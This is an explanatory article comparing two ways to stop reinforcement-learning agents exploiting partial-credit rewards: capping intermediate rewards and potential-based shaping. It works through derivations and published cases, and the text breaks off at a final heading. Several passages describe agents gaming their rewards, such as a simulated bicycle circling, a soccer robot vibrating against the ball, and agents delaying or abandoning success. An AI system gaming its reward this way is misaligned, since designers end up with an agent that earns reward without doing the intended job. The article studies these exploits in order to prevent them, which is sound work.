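# Capping intermediate rewards below the success reward in reinforcement learning, compared with potential-based shaping

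## Intermediate rewards and how they go wrong

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. In many tasks, the only reward the designer really cares about is the one for finishing the job, which an untrained agent may almost never reach. Designers therefore commonly add intermediate rewards, or partial credit, which the agent receives for progress whether or not it later succeeds. This practice has long produced agents that collect the intermediate rewards and neglect the job.

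Designers have two common safeguards against this. One keeps the total of all intermediate rewards below the reward for success. The other, potential-based shaping, rewards progress in a form that cancels out over the whole attempt. A small task can illustrate the terms needed to compare them.

### A grid with two routes

An agent starts somewhere in a grid of squares and has to reach a goal. It can go through a window, which always works, or pick up a key and use it to open a door, after which it reaches the goal 60% of the time and fails otherwise. Reaching the goal earns the success reward, R, which is 1 here. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of time.

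The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In this grid, it consists of the agent's square, whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open, so an agent with the key and an agent without it are in different states even on the same square. This is easy to forget when a reward depends on what the agent has already done. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of course slides on a 1999 paper of the same name, describes a grid in which the agent must collect numbered flags in order. The state there must also include which flags the agent has collected so far.

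An *action* is anything the agent can do in a state, such as moving one square or picking up the key. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each state. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with each reward multiplied by the discount factor γ once for every step of delay, where γ is a number from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17 (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*), so the agent has a mild reason to reach it sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. If episodes have a known, fixed length, designers can set γ to 1.

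An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected return. With γ = 1 and a reward only for success, the window route returns 1 and the door route returns 0.6 on average, so the optimal policy takes the window. With γ = 0.99, the door would be the better choice only if the window route were more than fifty steps longer than the door route.

### Why a reward for success alone is hard to learn from

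Suppose the window is ten moves from the start and only one sequence of moves leads there. An agent that picks among four directions at random will find that sequence about once in a million attempts (4^10 = 1,048,576). Most grids allow detours, so the odds are usually better. But until the first success, every attempt returns 0, so the agent has no evidence that one move is better than another.

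Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, points out that someone who rewards an animal or a child only for completing a complicated task may never give a reward. Trainers therefore reward small steps on the way, which psychologists call shaping. In Parr's example, a trainer teaching a dog to fetch slippers rewards it first for going into the closet on command, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. In psychological shaping, the trainer gradually changes what earns a reward, whereas in reinforcement learning the designer often keeps one fixed set of intermediate rewards throughout training. If the trainer kept rewarding the dog for entering the closet, it would have little reason to fetch the slippers.

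Delay makes learning harder even when the agent does receive some signal. Randløv (1998), in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* ("How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), describes an agent that turns the handlebars slightly one way, then the other, then back again, and receives a penalty because the bicycle has fallen over. The penalty doesn't show which turn caused the fall, so the agent needs many falls to sort good turns from bad ones. Her group at the Niels Bohr Institute trained a simulated rider whose only signal was a penalty for falling. Averaged over 40 agents, learning to stay up for 1,000 seconds took about 500 falls. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Even so, the task was fairly easy to learn from, because an untrained rider soon falls and so gets a signal on every attempt, whereas an agent looking for a distant goal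 may get none.

Still, Randløv also saw an advantage in sparse evaluation, and it counts against adding partial credit lightly. The designer only has to specify which outcomes are good and which are bad, without knowing how to reach them. Her example is Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, which learned by playing against itself. It needed more than a million games, came close to expert strength by 1995, and handled one opening position differently from the experts. When people analysed the two strategies, the program's turned out to be the better one. A designer who had paid for each step of the experts' opening might have trained that discovery away. (Backgammon also has the convenient property that somebody wins every game, so the reward never fails to arrive.)

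In the grid, the obvious way to give partial credit is to reward milestones, the recognisable stages of the task. The designer gives a reward of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.3 for opening the door. Both rewards are one-time, meaning the agent can receive each at most once per episode. If the key is three moves from the start, a random agent finds it about once in 64 attempts, even when only one sequence of moves leads there. The agent therefore has something to learn from within minutes. The window route passes no milestones, so it earns no intermediate reward.

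### The bicycle and the soccer robot

The best-known failure of partial credit came from the same bicycle project. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance, then wanted it to ride to a particular place while balancing. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent drove in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it gained reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the part that headed away. Klassen quotes their observation that this behaviour "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

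In Klassen's simplified version of the case, a bicycle stands on a short line of states with a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every move to the right. A step right now earns 2 and a step left still earns −1, so an agent that goes right and then left gains 1 and returns to the state where it began. A hundred such laps earn as much as the goal. If the episode has no length limit, another lap is always better than finishing, and raising the goal reward to 1,000 would only increase the number of laps needed to match it.

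*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), the paper behind Klassen's slides, describes a soccer-playing robot as well as the bicycle. The robot's trainers, David Andre and Astro Teller, rewarded it for touching the ball, since possession matters in soccer. It learned to stay beside the ball and "vibrate", touching it as often as it could. This is weaker evidence than the bicycle, because the paper relays it as a personal communication and gives no experimental details. But the mechanism is the same and is easy to believe. The robot was rewarded for touching the ball and not penalized for losing contact, so it could collect reward indefinitely by alternating between the two.

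Both designers rewarded sensible behavior, since a bicycle has to travel towards its destination and a soccer player needs the ball. The rewards failed because the agent could undo its progress without penalty and then be rewarded for repeating it. The key reward in the grid would have the same flaw if the agent could drop the key and collect another 0.2 for picking it up, since five pickups would match the success reward. The one-time rule prevents this by rewarding only the first pickup.

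The grid is still unsafe, because partial credit can also lead an agent to take a worse route without any repetition. With the two milestones, the door route returns 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.1 on average, against 1 for the window. An agent that learns this reward perfectly will choose the door route, which fails four times in ten, so the designer gets fewer successes. Both kinds of failure are reward exploits in the sense that matters to a designer, because the agent earns high reward without doing what the designer wanted.

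### Two remedies

The first remedy is to cap the total intermediate reward an agent can collect in one episode at a limit, B, set below R. The two milestones in the grid already satisfy such a cap, since each is rewarded only once and their rewards total 0.5. In the bicycle example, a cap would have prevented the agent from earning more than B by circling. With γ = 1 and no negative rewards, an episode that ends in failure returns at most B and one that ends in success returns at least R, so every success ranks above every failure. Discounting complicates the choice of B, because a late success is worth less than R while early partial credit keeps most of its value. The method is attractive because the designer needs only a list of intermediate rewards and a limit on their sum.

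Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number, the potential Φ, that expresses how promising the designer thinks the state is. At every step the agent receives an extra reward of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state). *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts this with direct shaping, which rewards the agent for the current value of Φ rather than for improvement in it. Under the potential-based form, an agent can't collect extra reward by staying in a promising state, and it loses what it gained by arriving if it leaves. In Klassen's version of the bicycle example, moving right still adds 3 to the reward, but moving left now subtracts 3. A lap therefore gives a total reward of −2, the ordinary penalty for two moves, so the agent no longer gains by circling. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards of this form leave the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as policy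 invariance, provided that the designer treats the end of the episode correctly.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

When someone calls an intermediate reward "safe", they may mean that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, that it helps the agent learn faster, or that it removes the exploit. A design can have any one of these properties and lack another.

In the grid example, the milestones total half of R, well below any sensible cap, yet they still move the optimal policy from the window to the door. A cap ensures that a successful episode earns more than a failed one, but the optimal policy depends on the average reward over possible outcomes. A 60% chance of success plus guaranteed partial credit can therefore have a higher average reward than a certain success without that credit.

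Policy invariance does not determine how fast the agent learns. A potential of zero in every state, for example, preserves the optimal policies but gives the agent nothing extra to learn from. A badly chosen potential can even slow learning by initially rewarding the agent for exploring in the wrong direction. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, complained that people had justified shaping by rules of thumb. They explained the speed-up formally in terms of the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions the agent must make before it gets informative feedback. A shorter horizon concentrates exploration on a critical region of the state space. Zhou, Raman and colleagues (2022), in *Tiered Reward*, likewise distinguish two jobs for a reward designer, expressing the desired behaviour and enabling the agent to learn it quickly,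 and consider the first hard enough by itself.

Faster learning also helps only if the agent learns the right route. The milestones in the grid would probably get an agent to the goal earlier in training than the success reward alone, because the key and the door guide it along the door route. A designer who looked only at how soon the first successes arrived would see an improvement, and might not notice that the success rate had settled at 60% when 100% was available.

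The third question is what a trained agent does. A statement about optimal policies answers it only in part, because training usually stops well short of the optimum. Suppose the soccer robot's total reward for touching the ball is capped at half the reward for a goal. Scoring is then worth more than any number of touches, but a robot that has not yet learned to score still gets the most reward it can by touching the ball until it reaches the cap. The cap limits how much reward the robot can get from this exploit, but whether the robot ever abandons it depends on whether it happens to score.

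The success reward itself can also be exploitable. Suppose the sensor that detects arrival at the goal also fires when the agent bumps into the wall behind it, and the wall is closer. The bump then earns R under the original reward, before the designer adds any partial credit. Capping intermediate rewards doesn't prevent this, because the bump earns the success reward. Potential-based shaping doesn't prevent it either, because, as Ng, Harada and Russell proved, it preserves the optimal policies of the original reward, including the one that runs into the wall.

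## Calculating how large intermediate rewards may be

A designer can check a set of intermediate rewards on paper before any training begins:

1. List every reward the agent can receive apart from the success reward, including small ones it receives at every step, such as a bonus for being near the goal.
2. Mark the rewards that the agent can collect more than once in an episode.
3. Find the largest total the agent could collect in one episode without succeeding. A one-time reward counts once, and a repeatable reward counts as many times as the agent could collect it before the time limit.
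4. Compare that total with the success reward, after discounting both to the start of the episode.

In the grid with the window and the door, the key and door rewards total 0.5. If the designer adds 0.02 for every step the agent takes, and an episode can last 200 steps, the total can rise to 4.5. The per-step reward is the smallest on the list, but it supplies 4 of that total. Limiting the reward on each step wouldn't help, because 200 small rewards still add up. The circling bicycle and the vibrating soccer robot both exploited rewards that the second step of the calculation would have marked.

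### Rewards at every step

Suppose the agent receives a reward c on every step until it finishes, and it is now one move from the goal. If it finishes now, it gets R. If it waits one step and then finishes, it gets c now and R a step later, which is worth c + γR. Finishing now is better only if R > c + γR, which rearranges to

c < (1 − γ)R.

The same limit applies to an agent that waits forever. A reward of c on every future step is worth c/(1 − γ), which is less than R exactly when c is less than (1 − γ)R. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the limit is 0.01. With γ = 1, the limit is zero, so the agent can increase its return by delaying success to collect any positive repeatable reward.

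(If the finishing step earns c as well, the limit is slightly higher, (1 − γ)R/γ, or 0.0101 here. The smaller figure is safe in both cases.)

The table shows what this means for an agent 30 steps from the goal, with γ = 0.99, R = 1 and a limit of 200 steps. The agent receives c on every step, including the last.

| Behaviour | Return with c = 0.02 | Return with c = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 1.27 | 0.88 |
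| Wanders for 200 steps and never finishes | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| Wanders and finishes on step 200 | 1.87 | 0.57 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, a success reward of 1 and an intermediate reward of c = 0.02 per step, the discounted intermediate rewards over thirty steps total 0.02 × (1 − 0.99^30)/0.01 = 0.52, and success on the thirtieth step adds 0.99^29 = 0.75. Over two hundred steps, the intermediate rewards total 1.73, and success on the last step adds only 0.14.

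So a reward of 2% of R is enough to make the agent delay reaching the goal for as long as it can. The optimal policy still succeeds at the last possible moment, so the problem would not show up in the success rate of a perfectly trained agent. Real agents are less precise. An agent that has learned to wander can gain only 0.14 by learning to finish, and a single mistake near the deadline loses that gain. The designer can remove the incentive to delay by lowering c below 0.01 or raising R above 2.

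The limit is lower when the agent has to leave the intermediate reward behind to reach the goal. The table assumes that the agent also collects c on the way to the goal. If it collects c only in one corner, 30 steps from the goal, then leaving now is worth 0.75, and staying one more step increases the return whenever c is above (1 − γ) × 0.75, or about 0.0075. A reward of 0.009 passes the simple test, but 200 steps of it are worth 0.78, which is more than leaving is worth, so the agent stays in the corner. For a source n steps from the goal, the limit is (1 − γ)γ^(n−1)R.

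### How discounting can defeat a cap

One-time rewards can't make an agent wait indefinitely, but with γ below 1 they can outweigh a late success even if they are much smaller than the success reward. For example, if a milestone gives a reward of 0.2, success gives 1, and γ = 0.99, the discounted milestone reward is 0.18 at step 10, while the discounted success reward is 0.05 at step 300. With these values, success is worth less than the milestone whenever it comes at least 161 steps later.

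An intermediate reward that is worth more to the agent than the distant success reward R does harm only when the agent has to choose between the two. If the milestone lies on the way to the goal, the agent collects both rewards. But if the milestone lies on a short route that ends in failure, and the only successful route is long and passes no milestones, the agent takes the short route and fails, even though intermediate rewards are capped at a fifth of R.

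For every success to be worth more than every failure, B must be smaller than the value of the least valuable success. If the agent could collect all its partial credit on the first step and might succeed as late as step T, this means B < γ^(T−1)R. The table gives this upper limit as a fraction of R.

| Latest possible success | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| Step 300 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
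| Step 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

The condition is conservative, since partial credit rarely arrives all at once. The limit depends heavily on γ and the length of the episode, so a designer who finds it too tight can shorten the episode or move γ closer to 1.

Moving γ closer to 1 lowers the limit on repeatable rewards. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the safe cap for a 300-step episode from 0.05 to 0.74 but cuts the per-step limit from 0.01 to 0.001. At γ = 1, B can be anything below R, but the agent must not be able to collect any positive reward indefinitely. A high γ with one-time rewards therefore suits long tasks. Small repeatable rewards are tolerable only where γ is clearly below 1 and successes come early.

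### Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues built a complete reward scheme around the per-step limit. Their scheme, Tiered Reward, is for tasks with some states to reach and others to avoid. The designer sorts all states into tiers by how desirable they are, and the agent receives the same reward for every state in a tier. The simplest version has three tiers: obstacles, the goal, and everything else, which they call the background. The episode ends at an obstacle or at the goal. For γ strictly between 0 and 1, the rewards must satisfy

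r_obstacle < r_background/(1 − γ) < r_goal.

The middle term is the value of wandering in the background forever. The right-hand inequality is the earlier per-step limit, with r_background in place of c and r_goal in place of R. The left-hand inequality prevents a step penalty so heavy that the agent gets a higher return by ending the episode in an obstacle than by continuing to walk.

It is easy to put the rewards in the right order and still make failure the better choice. Zhou and colleagues give an example on a small textbook grid with a lava state and γ = 0.9. The reward is −1 for lava, 0 for the goal and −0.9 everywhere else. Wandering forever therefore has a discounted return of −9, while stepping into the lava has a return of −1. Suppose the lava is one step away and the goal is three steps away. If we ignore the chance that a move slips, the agent gets −1 by stepping into the lava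 and −0.9 − 0.81 = −1.71 by going to the goal, so it does better by stepping into the lava.

#### What the scheme guarantees

Tiered Reward doesn't guarantee the highest success rate. Zhou and colleagues point out that designers may not have decided whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal is worth an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle. They therefore rank one policy above another only when it *dominates* the other. This means that, at every point in time, it is at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit an obstacle, and at some point it is strictly better on at least one of the two. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy dominates it.

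In the window-and-door grid, suppose a failure at the door counts as an obstacle. If the door route takes at least as long as the window route, the window route dominates. If the door route takes eight moves and the window route ten, neither dominates, because the door route has a 60% chance of success within eight moves, while the window route has no chance of success that early. Both routes are then Pareto-optimal, and a Tiered Reward could favour either, depending on its values and on γ.

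The guarantee is still useful because putting the rewards in the right order isn't enough to provide it. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled 1,000 rewards for the lava grid, all ranking lava below background and background below the goal. In 90.5% of cases, the resulting policy was dominated by another. That percentage depends on the grid and how they drew the samples. Some rewards that don't satisfy the inequality also work. With lava at −1, background at −0.1 and the goal at +1, wandering forever is worth exactly −1, the same as lava, so the left-hand inequality narrowly fails, but the resulting policy is still Pareto-optimal.

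The proof rests on what one step of delay does to the return. An episode that reaches the goal at step t returns γ^t × r_goal plus the background rewards before it. Arriving one step later changes this by

γ^t(1 − γ)[r_background/(1 − γ) − r_goal],

which the right-hand inequality makes negative. Reaching the goal later therefore always returns less, and by the same algebra, hitting an obstacle later always returns more. Now suppose that some policy dominates the optimal one. It tends to reach the goal sooner or more often, or to hit obstacles later or less often, and is never worse on either count. Its expected return must then be higher, which contradicts the assumption that the other policy was optimal. The argument never uses the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to another, so the same reward values work in any environment once the designer has sorted its states.

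#### More than three tiers

Designers who want to reward milestones can give each stage its own tier. With k tiers, numbered from worst to best, the condition becomes

r_1 < r_2/(1 − γ) < r_3/(1 − γ)² < … < r_k/(1 − γ)^(k−1) ≤ 0.

Every reward is now zero or negative, and a single step in one tier brings a larger penalty than staying forever in the tier above. Partial progress only reduces the agent's penalties, so the agent can't accumulate a positive total by lingering and has no reason to do so.

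In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues gave the top tier a reward of 0 and worked downwards with r_i = r_(i+1)/(1 − γ) − δ, where δ is a small constant. With γ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, six tiers receive 0, −0.1, −2.1, −42.1, −842.1 and −16,842.1. These values apply to their illustrative nine-by-nine grid, with the start and goal in opposite corners. With γ = 0.9, the lowest value would be −1,111.1.

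Tiers for milestones can also bring back the bias that the key and the door introduced earlier. Suppose the grid has five tiers: failure, no key, key, door open and goal. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, their rewards are −111.1, −11.1, −1.1, −0.1 and 0. The window route takes ten moves, while the door route reaches the key on move 3, opens the door on move 7 and ends on move 12. The window route spends nine moves in the no-key tier, with a reward of −11.1 each, so its discounted return is −68. The door route leaves that tier on its third move, and its return is about −38 even with a 40% chance of failure. The agent therefore takes the door route, although it is slower and less reliable.

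The theorem for more than three tiers allows this. It establishes that no other policy can visit the worst tier less while visiting each of the other tiers at least as much, and the window route skips the key and door tiers, so it doesn't meet that condition. With only three tiers, the agent would have chosen the window. A designer who keeps the five tiers can restore that choice by lowering the reward for failure to about −350, but the inequality doesn't require this, and the reward needed depends on the routes and their success rates.

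#### The learning experiments

Zhou and colleagues compared Tiered Reward with two alternatives. One was an action penalty, which gives −1 for every step and +1 at the goal. The other added potential-based shaping to the action penalty, using the tier rewards as the potential.

The first test used the grid with four numbered flags. Each number of collected flags, from zero to four, formed a tier, and the goal formed a sixth. The agent used Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the future return for each action in each state. Over 30 runs, it learned fastest with Tiered Reward. With the shaped reward, it learned orders of magnitude more slowly than even with the plain action penalty, because the potentials were negative and future rewards were discounted. In a tier with potential −1,111.1 and γ = 0.9, a step that stays in the tier earns an extra 111. The estimates started at zero, so actions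 the agent had already tried soon had higher estimates than untried ones, and it explored poorly. Starting all estimates at 100,000 removed this problem, but Tiered Reward still did better.

They then trained agents with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm for neural-network policies, on three small navigation tasks with image input, one of which required fetching a key and unlocking a door. Agents learned fastest with Tiered Reward in all three tasks. In a task with four connected rooms, however, agents trained with the shaped reward were ahead at first, and results varied widely between runs.

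Adding tiers usually sped up learning further, until the range of rewards became too wide. Neural networks train poorly on very large rewards, so the researchers rescaled all rewards to lie between −1 and 0. With γ = 0.99 and five tiers, the second-best tier then has a reward of about −0.000001, which is hard to distinguish from the goal's reward of 0. They set γ to 0.5 for these tests, but performance in the four-room task still fell steadily beyond five tiers.

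These results favor Tiered Reward over a step penalty and one rather crude potential, which is constant within each tier. Zhou and colleagues write that they are not arguing that shaping is ineffective. They didn't test capped milestone rewards, so the experiments don't show whether agents learn faster with those or with potential-based shaping.

### Building the cap

The simplest way to cap intermediate rewards is to give them only for one-time milestones, because B is then the sum of the milestone rewards. As with the flags, the state must record which milestones the agent has passed. But the agent gets no reward between milestones, so a long gap between two of them recreates the sparse-reward problem on a smaller scale.

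An episode budget allows more frequent rewards. A counter starts at B, each intermediate reward reduces it, and the agent gets no more intermediate rewards once it reaches zero. This caps the total from any intermediate reward, including repeatable ones, but it limits delay without preventing it. Suppose B = 0.5 and the agent receives c = 0.02 per step, so the budget lasts 25 steps. If the goal is ten steps away and γ = 0.99, going straight there returns 1.10, while finishing on step 25 returns 1.23, so the agent wastes 15 steps. The remaining budget must also be part of the state, since otherwise the same action in the same state sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't. An agent may also use up the whole budget on the easiest reward, leaving none to guide it through later stages. Separate budgets for each stage avoid that.

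A staged reward depends only on the highest stage the agent has reached. A designer can give the increase in stage value once, when the agent first enters a new stage. The key and door rewards work this way, and their total can't exceed the value of the top stage. Alternatively, the agent can receive the value of its current stage at every step. This ranks the stages correctly but doesn't cap the episode's total reward, because rewards accumulate for as long as the agent stays in a stage.

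Designers can also give partial credit only after an episode has ended in failure (outcome-gated credit). This changes how routes compare as well as the total reward.

### Staged rewards in robotics

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes in its review of the field that many recent robotics projects use only a success reward. Researchers have also put much effort into denser rewards, most of which apply at every step.

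Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, give a particularly clear formula. At every step, a robot in stage k receives

k + α × tanh(score),

where the score comes from a small neural network that has learned to tell attempts that got past stage k from attempts that didn't. The tanh function keeps its output between −1 and 1. With α below 1/2, the highest reward in one stage is always lower than the lowest reward in the next. Mu and colleagues use α = 1/3, so stage 1 rewards lie between 0.67 and 1.33 and stage 2 rewards between 1.67 and 2.33.

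They trained these rewards on some objects and reused them to train new agents on others, in three groups of simulated tasks (picking up objects, turning faucets and opening cabinet doors). The new agents did better than agents that received a flat k at stage k, which had little success within the training budget. In the picking and faucet tasks, they did almost as well as agents with hand-written rewards. A variant that summed the scores of all stages, instead of using only the current stage's score, performed much worse in the picking task. So both the ordering of stages and some guidance within each stage matter in practice.

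Whether such a reward makes the robot finish depends on when the episode ends. If the episode continues after success and the robot keeps receiving the top reward, moving up a stage raises every later reward, so the robot earns more by finishing sooner. But if the episode ends at the first success, the robot loses all future rewards by succeeding. Mu and colleagues set γ to 0.8. At that value, staying at stage 2 forever would earn a discounted total of 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10, which is more than a single reward of 3 for success. If the episode ends at success, the success reward therefore needs to be above p/(1 − γ), where p is the highest reward per step before success.

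The same question arises with robosuite, a software package for simulating robot arms. Its door-opening task gives 1.0 for an open door and, in the dense version, up to 0.25 for moving the arm close to the handle, with a further component for rotating it. These are rewards per step, so comparing 0.25 with 1.0 does not show whether the cap is low enough. An example set-up in robosuite's documentation uses a dense reward and 200-step episodes, in which hovering at the handle could earn 50. If the robot also receives 1.0 on every step with the door open, opening it at any time up to step 150 earns more than 50 from that reward alone. If the episode instead ended with a single reward of 1.0, hovering would earn far more than opening the door, since 0.25 is well above the per-step limit of 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

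ManiSkill2, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks, avoids positive accumulation in its hand-written cabinet reward, which Mu and colleagues reproduce. The reward's stage term starts at −7 and rises as the gripper reaches the handle, the door opens and the door comes to rest. Even when every term is at its best value, the total is −1.5 per step. Because every step is penalized, a robot that could end the episode by succeeding would do so as soon as possible. The danger, as in the lava example, is that if a failure also ended the episode, the robot could avoid many steps of penalties by failing early. The reward has more than 20 adjustable numbers, and its designers reported spending over a month on it.

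Stage rewards also need a rule for deciding which stage the robot is in. In *Beyond Pick-and-Place* (2021), a project on stacking irregular objects, each stage produces a reward between 0 and 1, and the active stage is the highest one that produces at least 0.1. A robot can also fall back a stage, for example by knocking over its own stack. *Good Robot!* (2019) handles this by setting the reward to zero for actions that undo progress. The robot still keeps the rewards it received for the first stack, so this doesn't cap the total if it can collect the same rewards again by rebuilding.

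The absolute size of the rewards affects learning even when the ordering is correct. Meta-World, a benchmark of 50 tasks for a simulated arm, has had two sets of dense rewards, and some researchers unknowingly compared results across them. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) tests the same methods on both. In the pick-and-place task, the older reward reaches about 1,200 per step, while the newer one starts at 0 and reaches 10 when the robot succeeds. The newer rewards for all 50 tasks stay within that range.

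The newer rewards raised the success rates of three methods on a set of ten tasks learned together, from 71% to 85%, from 26% to 74% and from 61% to 83%. McLean and colleagues attribute this mainly to the rewards' similar scale across tasks, which makes future returns easier for the agent to estimate. The comparison doesn't isolate scale, because the newer rewards also differ in design. The older ones prescribed a sequence of movements, such as lifting the gripper high enough to clear any wall, and for some tasks an agent could optimize them without reaching a high success rate. The designers of the newer rewards found that a maximum of 10 per step worked significantly better than a maximum of 1. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change the optimal policy or any of the ratios in this kind of calculation, so a designer can choose the ratios first and then adjust the overall scale to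 suit the learning algorithm.

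## What a cap guarantees about the best policy

With γ = 1 and no negative rewards, a cap below R ranks every successful episode above every failed one. If the task involves no chance, a policy that always picks the same action in the same state always produces the same episode, so the best such policy succeeds whenever success is possible. *Reward Bound for Behavioral Guarantee of Model-based Planning Agents* (2024) proves a version of this for agents that predict the results of different action sequences and select the one with the highest discounted reward. Such an agent always selects a sequence that reaches the goal if the discounted reward at the goal exceeds the total reward of every sequence that misses it.

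Chance breaks the link between ranking episodes and ranking policies. In the grid with the window and the door, where B = 0.5 and R = 1, the possible episodes rank as the cap promises:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| Door route, success | 1.5 |
| Window route, success | 1.0 |
| Door route, failure | 0.5 |

But the agent can choose only the route, not whether the episode succeeds, and the door route's average return of 1.1 is still higher than the window's. The agent keeps the 0.5 whether or not it reaches the goal, so the credit effectively rewards it for choosing the door.

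### How much success the agent can give up

The cap still limits the damage, and a few lines of algebra give the limit. Let p be the probability that a policy succeeds and C its average intermediate reward, so that its expected return is pR + C. Write p* and C* for the policy with the highest achievable success probability, and p̂ and Ĉ for the policy that is optimal under the capped reward. Because the second policy is optimal under that reward,

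p̂R + Ĉ ≥ p*R + C*,

which rearranges to

p̂ ≥ p* − (Ĉ − C*)/R.

Both averages lie between 0 and B, so they differ by at most B, and therefore

p̂ ≥ p* − B/R.

In the grid, this guarantees a success rate of at least 1 − 0.5 = 50%, and the door route succeeds 60% of the time. The bound can't be improved without knowing more about the task. If the door route succeeded only 51% of the time, it would still return 1.01 and beat the window.

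The middle line of the derivation depends on the difference in credit between the two policies, so the bias would vanish if the window route also passed milestones worth 0.5. The door route's success probability is 0.4 lower, so it has the higher return only if its extra credit exceeds 0.4. Reducing the milestones to 0.12 and 0.18 gives it a return of 0.9, and the window route is best again. If the door route succeeded 95% of the time, the agent would still prefer it with these smaller milestones, but the success rate would be only five percentage points below the window route's. With a small cap, the agent can prefer the less successful of two policies only when their success rates are similar.

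Designers rarely know p*, but the same argument works with the success rate of any known policy in its place. If a hand-written controller succeeds 80% of the time and B is a tenth of R, the optimal policy under the capped reward succeeds at least 70% of the time. If training stops early, at a policy whose expected return is within ε of the highest possible, the bound falls by a further ε/R.

With discounting (γ < 1), the algebra still holds if p is the average discounted success reward divided by R. An agent can then lose up to B/R in p by succeeding later, less often, or both.

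*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) uses a similar argument for a different class of added rewards, which come from a bounded potential that never decreases. It proves that shaping can give any policy only a limited "artificial advantage", so a policy that maximises the shaped return is also nearly optimal for the original return.

### Comparing the cap with p*R

The guarantee p* − B/R is informative only if it is positive, which requires B < p*R. For a hard task, this is much stricter than B < R.

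Suppose the success reward R is 1, the cap B on partial credit is 0.5, and only two policies are available. One succeeds 30% of the time and earns no partial credit, while the other always earns 0.5 in partial credit and never succeeds. The first returns 0.3 on average and the second 0.5, so the optimal policy never succeeds, even though every success outscores every failure. A designer should therefore compare B with p*R, where p is the highest achievable success rate, rather than with R. Here B would have to be below 0.3 to guarantee that the optimal policy ever succeeds, and no more than 0.03 to guarantee that its success rate is within three percentage points of p.

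The comparison matters most when one agent trains on tasks of varying difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a p* of 0.9, the other half have 0.1, and B is 0.2. On the easier tasks, the optimal policy still succeeds at least 70% of the time. On the harder ones, it may never succeed and collect only partial credit. If the easier tasks were unaffected, the average success rate would fall by only five percentage points, so the designer has to check the hard tasks separately.

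### Paying partial credit only on failure

Outcome-gated credit removes part of the bias because every success returns exactly R. The door route then returns 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, so the window route, which returns 1, is best.

To find the general limit, note that a policy with success probability p earns pR from its successes and at most (1 − p)B from its failures. The optimal policy must return at least p*R, so

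p̂R + (1 − p̂)B ≥ p*R.

Solving for p̂ gives a minimum success rate of (p*R − B)/(R − B), and a maximum loss of

p* − p̂ ≤ B(1 − p*)/(R − B).

When p* = 1, the loss is zero, so a policy that always succeeds remains optimal. Otherwise, a smaller bias remains. If the window stuck a quarter of the time, its route would return 0.75 and the door route would still return 0.8. The agent would choose the door, and its probability of success would be 15 percentage points lower, within the limit of 25.

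*ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) uses a reward of this kind for agents that follow written instructions in a grid world. For an instruction such as "put the red ball next to the green key", the agent gets a bonus for completing a simpler instruction that helps, such as going to the red ball. One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simpler instruction, and another learns during training which ones are relevant. To avoid the circling bicycle's problem, *ELLA* gives each bonus at most once per episode. If the episode succeeds, *ELLA* subtracts all its bonuses from the final reward.

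This arrangement gives the agent feedback as soon as it makes progress, a benefit lost if the designer withholds all reward until the outcome. Because the agent discounts later rewards more heavily, cancelling a bonus λ received at step t requires subtracting λγ^(t−N) at the final step N, which is more than λ. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 at step 10 requires a subtraction of 0.49 if the agent succeeds at step 100. If it succeeds at step 300, the subtraction is about 3.7, and with R = 1 the final reward is negative, so the agent would do better not to finish. This is another form of the discounting problem with ordinary caps, and it has the same remedies.

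On some of these instruction-following tasks, agents trained with ELLA needed less experience than those trained with a standard method or an earlier language-based reward. *EAGER* (2022) follows the same scheme but gives a bonus when a question about the instruction can be answered correctly from the agent's behaviour so far. Each question gives a bonus only once, and the bonus is small enough that no failed episode receives more reward than a successful one from the optimal policy.

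Both projects aim for policy invariance. Showing that every success returns more than every failure is enough to establish invariance when the agent can be certain of success, but not when the best policy sometimes fails. With the sticking window, for example, every failure returns at most 0.5 and every success returns 1, yet the credit still changes the optimal policy.

Outcome-gated credit also reduces the reward for finishing the task. An agent that has earned 0.5 in credit gains only another 0.5 by reaching the goal, whereas an ordinary cap would give it the full 1. This is why the loss formula has R − B in the denominator. As B approaches R, the agent gains almost nothing by turning a near miss into a success.

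### Milestones on every successful route

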